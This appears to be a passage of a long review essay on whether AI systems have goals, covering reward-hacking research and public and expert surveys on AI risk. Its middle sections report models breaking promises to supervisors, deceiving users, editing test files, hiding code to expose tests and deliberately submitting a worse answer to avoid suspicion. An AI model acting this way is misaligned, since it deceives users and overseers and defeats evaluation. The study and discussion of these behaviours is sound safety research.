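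Drexler's objection would apply to the standard case for AI risk as Swoboda and colleagues summarise it. In their summary, an AI would likely prioritise its own continued operation whatever its ultimate purpose. This assumes that the AI acts on an ultimate purpose, which Drexler disputes. The review doesn't defend the assumption, and the argument about chances to intervene starts from the premise, accepted for the sake of discussion, that AI could have goals that conflict with human values.

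The review's criticism of that argument applies to Drexler's own proposal. He wants some AI systems to draft plans, people to choose among them, and other AI systems to carry out tasks with limited authority. This resembles a suggestion from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the review quotes. Pinker's way of dealing with an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues consider this the most promising kind of intervention, but they point out that people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and then all refrain from building it. They note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the institute.)

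### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

During training, reward changes a model's weights whether or not the model feels or wants anything. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued against some researchers' earlier assumption that a model trained on reward would make reward its goal.

Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's processing at those moments concerns rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens habits to do with them. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it could seize the button. But pressing it would only make the robot more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to care about that.

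He also answers the argument that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who care about food, friends and sex, and many of them use contraception. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, as moving right did in CoinRun.

Turner's argument supports the doubters less than it may appear to, because a model can lack the goal of getting reward and still have other goals. Turner expected the robot in his example to end up steering towards clean rooms. He even relied on instrumental convergence, arguing that a robot that cared about rubbish would refuse to press its reward button because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

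Turner limited his argument to a common family of training algorithms. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that a system starts reinforcement learning with no knowledge of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he acknowledges that language models learn about reward during pretraining. They may therefore do some reasoning about reward from the start, and training could reinforce it. He now considers models that pursue reward for its own sake more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

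Turner's remaining confidence comes from separating two behaviors that people call "reward hacking". A model may find an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into its code. Or it may pursue the score itself, for example by rewriting the program that assigns it. Models often do the first. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to nudge the model Claude gradually towards the second. Claude altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

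One commenter on the essay thought this distinction missed something about models such as OpenAI's o3. In the commenter's view, o3 "wants" to solve the task, and it treats the task as something closer to whatever earns reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests can count as solving it.

A model's written reasoning can't settle whether it pursues reward. In an extract published by OpenAI, a model deciding how to answer a survey about power-seeking wrote "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)". Turner points out that these words might express a real pursuit of reward, or be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of what people write about AI, or a plan to use reward for some other end. To find out whether reward guides a model's choices, researchers have to change what the model believes about reward and watch its behaviour.

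### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to create conditions in which the two would behave differently.

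They started with two copies of the same model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code that builds lists with comprehensions (a compact notation in the Python language), while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions. If R is that proportion, the measure is:

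gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and near zero for one that ignores both. For many comparisons, the researchers first convert each rate R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a model that already uses comprehensions 95 per cent of the time has little room to use them more.

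A "belief" here is information that the model has absorbed and can act on. The term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer and never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so a copy can't produce the result by imitating what it has read.

Højmark and colleagues could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise that it was being tested. In one trial of that approach, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

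The researchers contrasted the grader's preferences with someone else's because an earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preferences, had failed. In that version, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law favoured comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and it began to use comprehensions. A model given only the grader's preferences could likewise conclude that users want the same thing.

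To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, each to please one of the grader, users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please. In the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users on short Python tasks was 81 percentage points. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

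### The promise experiment

The study focused mainly on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

On questions of coding style, the later checkpoints followed the grader more than the earlier ones, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and uneven on others. The checkpoints' behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

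A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then received a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

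| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion about doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by about 68.

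The late checkpoint broke promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They did teach one copy to stop lying, and that copy kept its promise 91 per cent of the time even though its documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies followed the grader, whether that meant keeping the promise or breaking it.

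In an example the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's supposed demand for honesty, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and wrote "This is explicit deception" before breaking its promise without telling the user. In a different test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in reports to a regulator, beliefs about the grader again made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

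This is good evidence that beliefs about reward can control what a model does, including whether it deceives someone. But it doesn't show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which would mean reliably choosing reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His published prediction also requires the model to interfere with the reward signal. The late checkpoint completed its task and did not interfere with the grader.

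### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them whenever the tests passed. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the versions from before this training, using the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks.

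After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, its average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points to 86. The average covers three contests, which set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents were also about OpenAI, which may mean less to a model from another company.

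The documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only that one trick would not explain why the model changed its coding style to suit the grader, so the training apparently had a broader effect.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer models:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate it had detected in any public model on its standard agent set-up. The model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it would face.
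- Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious".
- In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
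- When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

The Claude Fable 5 result is particularly useful because it comes from a model's internals and doesn't depend on invented documents. It suggests that the model's representation of the grader had some effect on its behavior. None of these cases shows that a model values reward for its own sake.

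### How far the results reach

Nobody used these o3 checkpoints as a product. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noticed that the released o3 had lower scores than the checkpoints and suggested that safety training might explain this. In another copy of the discussion, someone replied that such training had "definitely not completely undone" the tendency, and that the biggest question was how much of it remained hidden. The same person gave figures for how often models reason about oversight in ordinary use. Reviewers had confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns. The person thought these were probably undercounts, and a model can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Even so, 87 per cent would be a very poor estimate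 of how often ChatGPT breaks its word.

The effect also depends on context. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, and most of the tasks they used were short programming exercises. A model that follows the grader when it writes code might still follow the user in conversation. The promise test also resembled situations in the documents, which may have helped the model recall them.

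The method has other limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models. Training on invented documents might change a model in unintended ways, although the researchers found no alternative explanation for the growth. Most settings used a single training run. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with largely overlapping documents, the final rates differed by at most 4 points, far less than the 78-point gap in the promise test. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may fail to recall the documents in a complicated task. Future models might also detect that someone has altered their beliefs.

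The definition counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it feels a desire for reward or experiences nothing at all. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing the model.

### What happens to the everyday argument

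| Premise | In the light of the study |
|---|---|
| AI feels no pleasure | Still open, since nobody measured feeling |
| Reward means nothing to AI | False of the late o3 checkpoint, if "means nothing" implies that beliefs about reward don't affect what it does |
| AI does only what its makers program it to do | False: the late checkpoint acted against what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted |
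| Someone can always switch AI off | Still open, since the study did not measure resistance to shutdown |
| AI is not capable enough to be dangerous | Still open, since breaking a promise in a coding test takes little capability |

The result also counts against one of the two premises about wanting, depending on what "wants" means. Suppose the late checkpoint feels nothing. It still deceived its supervisor to get a result that it believed the grader would reward. Either this counts as wanting, and something can want without feeling, or it doesn't, and something can act against people without wanting anything. The harm was tiny, though, and the result is far from showing that AI will escape human control.

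Drexler could give a good answer. He named reinforcement learning as one route to contingent agency, and he predicted that selection would produce systems very good at pleasing whoever judges them. The model that broke promises to satisfy its grader fits that prediction well. It was also responding to a task someone had given it, and it showed no sign of wanting to persist afterwards.

He could add that learned patterns are easier to change than basic drives, and that a few thousand documents were enough to cut promise-breaking from 87 to 9 per cent. This is less convincing, because the documents changed what the model believed about the grader but not its tendency to follow the grader. Training could remove that tendency, but developers would struggle to tell whether it had, since a model that follows the grader can pass safety training by behaving well whenever it expects to be checked.

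His point about imitation has some experimental support. Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, and this alone changed how often the models hacked rewards. Most of the change came in the first 64 steps of training. Part of what looks like a goal may therefore come from training on text about AI systems that chase reward. Imitation does not easily explain why o3 followed the grader more as its reinforcement learning went on, although that training may have strengthened a pattern the model had first learned from text.

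Boudry could say that the late checkpoint gained nothing from its lie and so, by his definition, only appeared to deceive, since no copy of it spread further because the tests passed. He could add that its target varied with context, as he says the targets of digital systems do. But his description of those targets as narrow fits less well, since the later checkpoints sided with the grader on quotation marks, error handling and honesty. Reward during training also makes some patterns of behaviour more common at the expense of others. Although this feedback loop is not reproduction, it can strengthen the tendency to satisfy a grader because that tendency succeeds, much as genes, on Boudry's account, spread without conscious intention.

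A related problem with the comparison to domestication is that selecting a model for good behaviour doesn't tell developers whether it is obedient or seeking reward. Boudry accepts that developers will have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, as dog breeders did before anyone understood genetics. Breeders could rely on this because a dog that seems friendly usually is. But a reward-seeking model and an obedient one look the same for as long as the grader rewards obedience.

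Neither Drexler nor Boudry has to accept that current models have anything like an animal's will to live. A model that gave up reward on one task to keep itself running for later ones would be much harder for them to explain. Højmark and colleagues gave the o3 checkpoints a task in which a model could sabotage a script that was about to shut it down, but they used the task only to measure coding style.

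## What Americans say when they reject the extinction warning

Most people who doubt the warnings have never read Drexler or Boudry, and they may have quite different reasons. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the extinction statement, which ranks the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then asked them to explain their answers briefly. Of these, 31.2 per cent disagreed with the statement.

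Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) sorts 342 explanations from people who disagreed into themes. Lance Bush coded the answers, and David Moss then reviewed his work and coded them again. An answer could receive several codes. They coded what people wrote, not what it might imply, so someone who wrote only that AI was nothing to worry about did not count as denying that it could cause extinction.

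| Theme | Share of the 342 answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm, often because it is not sentient or has no emotions | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
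| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

About 17 people, or 1.5 per cent of everyone surveyed, objected that AI was not capable of causing harm. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share among people who disagree with the warning could be from about 3 to 8 per cent.

Rethink Priorities recruited a non-random sample through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and did not weight the results to match the population. In its earlier survey, which it did treat as an estimate for the whole population, 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. According to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, Prolific users see less risk in AI than people recruited through the polling company Ipsos, even after adjusting for demographic differences. The people who disagreed were also young, with a median age of 30. Among the younger half, 43.3 per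 cent mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8 per cent of the older half, so that theme would probably be less dominant in a sample with more older people.

### Objections that have nothing to do with goals

The wording of the statement probably contributed to the most common objection. Many people complained about the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and others named climate change as the more urgent problem. Someone can reject the comparison and still want governments to do something about AI. One respondent who didn't believe in an extinction risk wanted people to use AI carefully and monitor it. Another thought the real danger was governments using AI against their own citizens. So not all of these people thought AI was harmless.

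Most of the people Rethink Priorities quotes under "not yet" thought that the danger was remote or that AI was not advanced enough. A few cited their own experience. One had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and said that 39 years later it still hadn't happened. Another said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down text messages.

Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents treated AI's present limits as reason enough not to worry now. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that the danger will develop slowly enough for people to respond in time. This may be true, and LeCun has defended something like it, but few respondents stated it. Objections based on AI's present limits can also become outdated. One respondent thought AI was just taking information and rewriting it, but said there might be cause for concern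 "in a few years".

### Claims about goals appear under several themes

The 5.0 per cent figure leaves out many people who made some claim about what AI can do on its own. Several of them are in the "control" theme. Rethink Priorities published ten examples from that theme, and five mention that people program AI. One respondent wrote that AI "will only do as programed". This is the mistaken belief that engineers write a system's behaviour line by line. Another reasoned that companies must control exactly what their AI does because they have filtered out illegal and sexual content, but a company can filter some outputs without controlling everything its system does.

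Other answers under "control" contain no such mistake. Two people thought AI would be safe if governments regulated it or developers handled it properly from the start, which is compatible with AI having its own goals. A third admitted they didn't fully understand AI and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. That is a good question, and Russell and LeCun disagreed about the answer.

The answers under "not capable" come closest to the everyday argument. One person thought AI probably had no reason to take over because AI systems "don't experience actual emotion". This reasoning fails because a system can have a functional goal without feeling a want. But the same theme includes people who said that AI was not intelligent or powerful enough, so fewer than 5.0 per cent may have been relying on its lack of feelings.

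Respondents in other categories made similar remarks. One of the two people who mentioned AI's lack of a body also didn't understand why it "would want us to be extinct". Someone under "not yet" wrote that AI was not intelligent enough to make its own decisions. Under "science fiction", a respondent said that computers work off programs, then conceded that they also learn and keep growing in knowledge, but still couldn't see them taking over.

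The three most relevant themes, "control", "not capable" and "no physical body", received about 49 codes between them, and at least one person received two of these codes. This gives a rough ceiling of 48 people, or 14 per cent of those who disagreed, assuming that all of them were making a claim about AI's goals or autonomy. Excluding the people who trusted regulation would lower the figure, and including the stray remarks under other themes would raise it. A better estimate would require recoding the answers by premise.

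### How many people think AI has intentions

Researchers can also study these beliefs by asking people about them directly. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people find it hard to report accurately what they believe about the nature of AI, so researchers often ask whether they think it has particular capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

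The survey company Verasight asked Americans in September 2025 whether their main AI assistant "has intentions". In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47 per cent said it probably or definitely does not, 37 per cent said it probably or definitely does, and 16 per cent were not sure. Each figure has a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. The margin for the 10-point gap between "does not" and "does" is wider, at roughly 12 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

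Verasight presents this as a result about Americans, but only 353 of the survey's 1,519 participants answered the question. Another question in the survey also has exactly 353 answers, and Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* describes the people who answered it as adults who have used AI for mental health or emotional support. The question about intentions probably went to the same group. It can't have gone to everyone who uses AI, because 62 per cent of participants, or about 940 people, had used AI tools in the past month, according to Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025). People who use a chatbot for emotional support may be more likely than others to see intentions in it. If so, 37 per cent is too high for the country as a whole.

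Older but more representative figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American opinion, which began in 2021. In the 2023 results, reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), people gave AI an average of 4.04 out of 10 for having intentions. Language models scored 42.8 out of 100 for having their own motivations and 41.6 for deciding their own goals. These averages are a little below the middle of the scale, but they don't show how many people believe that AI has goals. An average of 41.6 could mean that nearly everyone was unsure, or that 58 per cent were certain that language models don't decide their own goals and 42 per cent were certain that they do.

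The AIMS data also suggest that the public distinguishes goals from feelings at least partly, a distinction missing from the everyday argument. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked 1,099 adults about fourteen capacities of language models, then used factor analysis to group questions that people tend to answer alike. Seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals formed one group. Having feelings and experiencing emotions formed another, though these two questions were also weakly linked to the group about goals. The third group was mostly about reasoning and being friendly or safe.

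Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more mind to language models tended to see less existential risk. We would expect the opposite if doubts about AI risk came mainly from seeing no mind in AI. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because their measure of mind averages fourteen capacities, including friendliness and upholding human values, and only three concern power, motivations and goals. People who think a model is friendly have an obvious reason to fear it less, so the correlation doesn't show whether attributing goals to AI, taken alone, goes with more worry or less.

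### What people have in mind when they think of AI

Whether someone says AI has intentions probably depends on which AI system they picture. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what type of AI first came to mind (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI agents (Pew Research Center, 2026, full results).

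Pew did not ask whether AI has goals, but its result may help explain why many people think AI has none. Boudry's picture of a machine that does nothing until someone asks it something fits a chatbot better than an agent, and very few people think of agents first. About half of the adults in Pew's survey didn't use chatbots, so many of them were presumably judging AI by what they had heard.

Small changes in wording matter too. In the AIMS results for 2023, 18.8 per cent of people said that some existing AI is sentient. In a study described in University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, two-thirds of people thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. Anyone who isn't certain that the answer is zero can easily say yes to "some degree", while "sentient" suggests something closer to a full inner life. "Has intentions" has the same problem, because one person may take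 it to mean that the assistant feels a desire and another that it is working towards something.

### Polls from late 2026

By autumn 2026, concern was much more common than indifference. In September, 73 per cent of the adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent of adults thought development was too fast. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people could give that answer whether they think control will be easy or fear it will fail.

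Neither poll's results show whether people think AI has goals, but Quinnipiac asked which kind of harm concerned them more. Of those polled, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people worry about both. In a September poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

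People who distrust AI also say little about its goals when they explain why. The polling firm Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025, and two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation (Civiqs, *Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Someone could have all of these worries without believing that AI has goals.

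### Why a common belief is rarely a stated reason

In the AIMS results, 57.2 per cent of people agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. In the same year, only 8.8 per cent of people who rejected the extinction statement mentioned control. Those who rejected the statement were probably at least as confident as the general public that humanity can control AI, so most of those who believed this must not have mentioned it.

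This is what one would expect when people are asked for a brief explanation. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent can answer by saying so, without adding that AI is controllable, that it has no feelings, or that the danger is a century away. People also leave out what seems obvious, so someone who has always assumed that computers do what they are told may not think to write it down.

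A belief also does little to explain a disagreement if it is common on both sides. Suppose that 47 per cent of all adults think AI has no intentions, as in Verasight's survey, and that 73 per cent are concerned about human survival, as in Quinnipiac's. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of adults must hold both views, and their belief that AI has no intentions does not prevent their concern. This is only an illustration, because Verasight probably surveyed a particular group of adults, and it asked about present assistants, while Quinnipiac asked about future systems. A person could consistently think that today's chatbots have no intentions and that their successors will.

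The same differences rule out most direct comparisons between the surveys:

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 342 Prolific users who rejected the extinction statement | Their reasons, in their own words | 5.0% mentioned that AI is not capable of harm |
| *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2023 | A national sample | Whether language models decide their own goals | Average of 41.6 out of 100 |
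| Verasight, 2025 | 353 people, probably users of AI for emotional support | Whether their main AI assistant has intentions | 47% no, 37% yes, 16% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | A national sample | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Subtracting 5.0 from 47, for instance, would not give the share of people who hold the belief without relying on it, because 5.0 is a share of people who had already rejected the statement, while 47 includes people who may be very worried about AI. Comparing 41.6 with 37 also does not show that belief in AI goals fell between 2023 and 2025, because one is an average rating and the other is a percentage of people.

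### Reasons given after the fact

Rethink Priorities warns that participants' explanations may be rationalisations, since people are often unaware of what led them to a view. The order of its questions makes this more likely, because participants chose whether to agree or disagree before explaining their choice. Anyone who had answered from a general impression then had to find a reason for their answer.

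Suppose someone writes that AI has no emotions. That belief may have led them to reject the warning. Or they may have rejected it because nobody they know takes it seriously, and thought about emotions only when asked in the survey to explain. The coders would give the sentence the same code in either case.

People may sincerely give a reason for a view that they would hold even without it. Rethink Priorities points out that a person's judgement may be over-determined, meaning that they have several reasons, any one of which would be enough. About five of the 17 people who said that AI was not capable of harm also said outright that it would not cause extinction. Some may have meant that AI would not cause extinction because it was not capable of harm. Others may have had additional reasons, and would still reject the extinction warning if they learned that a system without feelings can pursue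 a goal.

The opposite error is just as possible. Someone who doubts the warning only because they believe machines want nothing might write only that nuclear war is worse, because the statement had just mentioned it. The share of people for whom the belief is decisive could therefore be lower or higher than 5.0 per cent.

Rethink Priorities suggests longer interviews, larger surveys that measure each belief directly, and tests of what happens when people read information that contradicts a misconception. Interviews would help with answers that are too short to interpret. Researchers need experiments to find out which beliefs are decisive. For example, some participants could read about an AI system that is autonomous and others about one that has feelings, and then rate how threatening they find it.

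## What 111 AI researchers believe about goals and shutdown

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 people who study or build AI about each of their beliefs separately, which helps because people leave things out when they explain themselves briefly. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe.) These people know how training works, so few of them can think that engineers write a model's behaviour line by line, but 37 per cent still agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.

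### Where the statements came from

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. The averages he gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered.

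Field took his statements from interviews by Vael Gates, who asked 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022 what they thought of the main arguments for AI risk. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the objections, and reworded the top nine as statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Gates's interviews included a question about the argument that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. 55 people accepted the argument at some point in the conversation, while 36 did not. The most common reasons for rejecting it were that nobody would design the system's objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would oversee it. Both resemble LeCun's replies to Russell in 2019, and neither requires AI to lack goals. The counts are rough because one person did most of the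 coding, and anyone who ever accepted the argument counted as accepting it, even if they also raised objections.

### The main answers

Several of Field's statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average on the five-point scale.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
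|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
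| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The 37 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the statement about goals combines several claims. Drexler, for example, expects AI systems to behave in goal-directed ways but without a basic drive to survive, so he might reasonably agree or disagree with it. Some of those who agreed may have meant that AI will not feel wants, and others that it will pursue only the goals people give it. The statement about self-preservation is also ambiguous. Russell's coffee robot guards its off switch so that it can get coffee, and some people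 would not call that a drive.

Of the respondents, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 14 per cent must have agreed with both. Their belief about goals didn't rule out concern, perhaps because they were thinking of misuse. The statement about catastrophic risks wasn't limited to a particular cause.

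By the same arithmetic, at least 20 per cent thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, and often hears other people say 50, could sensibly agree with both statements.

The average answers of safety researchers and academics differed by about half a point on whether AIs will be tools without goals, but by 1.6 points on whether people can always turn AIs off and by 1.3 points on whether AGI is too far away to matter. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds in a larger sample, beliefs about goals are not the main difference between the most worried researchers and the rest.

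### Tools and agents

Field then drew a network to show which beliefs go together, linking two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise together in a perfect linear relationship, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises in a perfect linear relationship.

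Two clusters appeared. In the one he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought AIs will have no goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. They wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety research. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation also tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build AGI.

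Beliefs can be correlated without dividing researchers into two camps, so the evidence for Field's description of the clusters as two distinct worldviews is weaker than it sounds. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light group. Field also chose the five statements in his network because they had the strongest correlations, which makes the clusters look tidier than the full set of answers would.

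The clusters are correlations, so they can't show which belief leads a researcher to dismiss the risks. A researcher may think the risks are overstated because they believe AI will have no goals, or because they believe people can always turn it off. Or they may have decided early on that the subject was science fiction and answered every question accordingly.

Whether researchers agreed that some AIs may have welfare of their own had little connection with their other answers, including those about AI risk. If they had relied on the everyday argument that AI is harmless because it feels nothing, we would expect those who thought AI might feel something to be more worried.

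### Who had heard of instrumental convergence

Field also asked how well people knew certain technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that Russell's coffee robot illustrates. In the body of the paper, 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 16 per cent must have known a little, so at least 37 per cent had heard of the term. In his abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21 per cent had.

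Researchers who don't know a term may still be familiar with the idea. In the same survey, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard name for choosing a model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Many of them presumably do this at work without using the name. Likewise, at least 14 per cent of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI although they had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence".

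Of the people who were more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field reports no significance test for the difference. The percentages fit 12 of 41 people in the first group and 29 of 70 in the second, which would mean that he counted people who knew the term only a little as familiar with it. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 18 points, so there may be no real difference.

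Field found a larger gap for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of those who knew the term, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. These percentages match 4 people out of 26 and 35 out of 85, and a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the seven safety researchers may account for much of it. They averaged 1.29 on this statement, so none of them agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, excluding them leaves 4 out of 19, or 21 per cent, who agreed. The gap is then 20 points, which is about as large as its margin of error.

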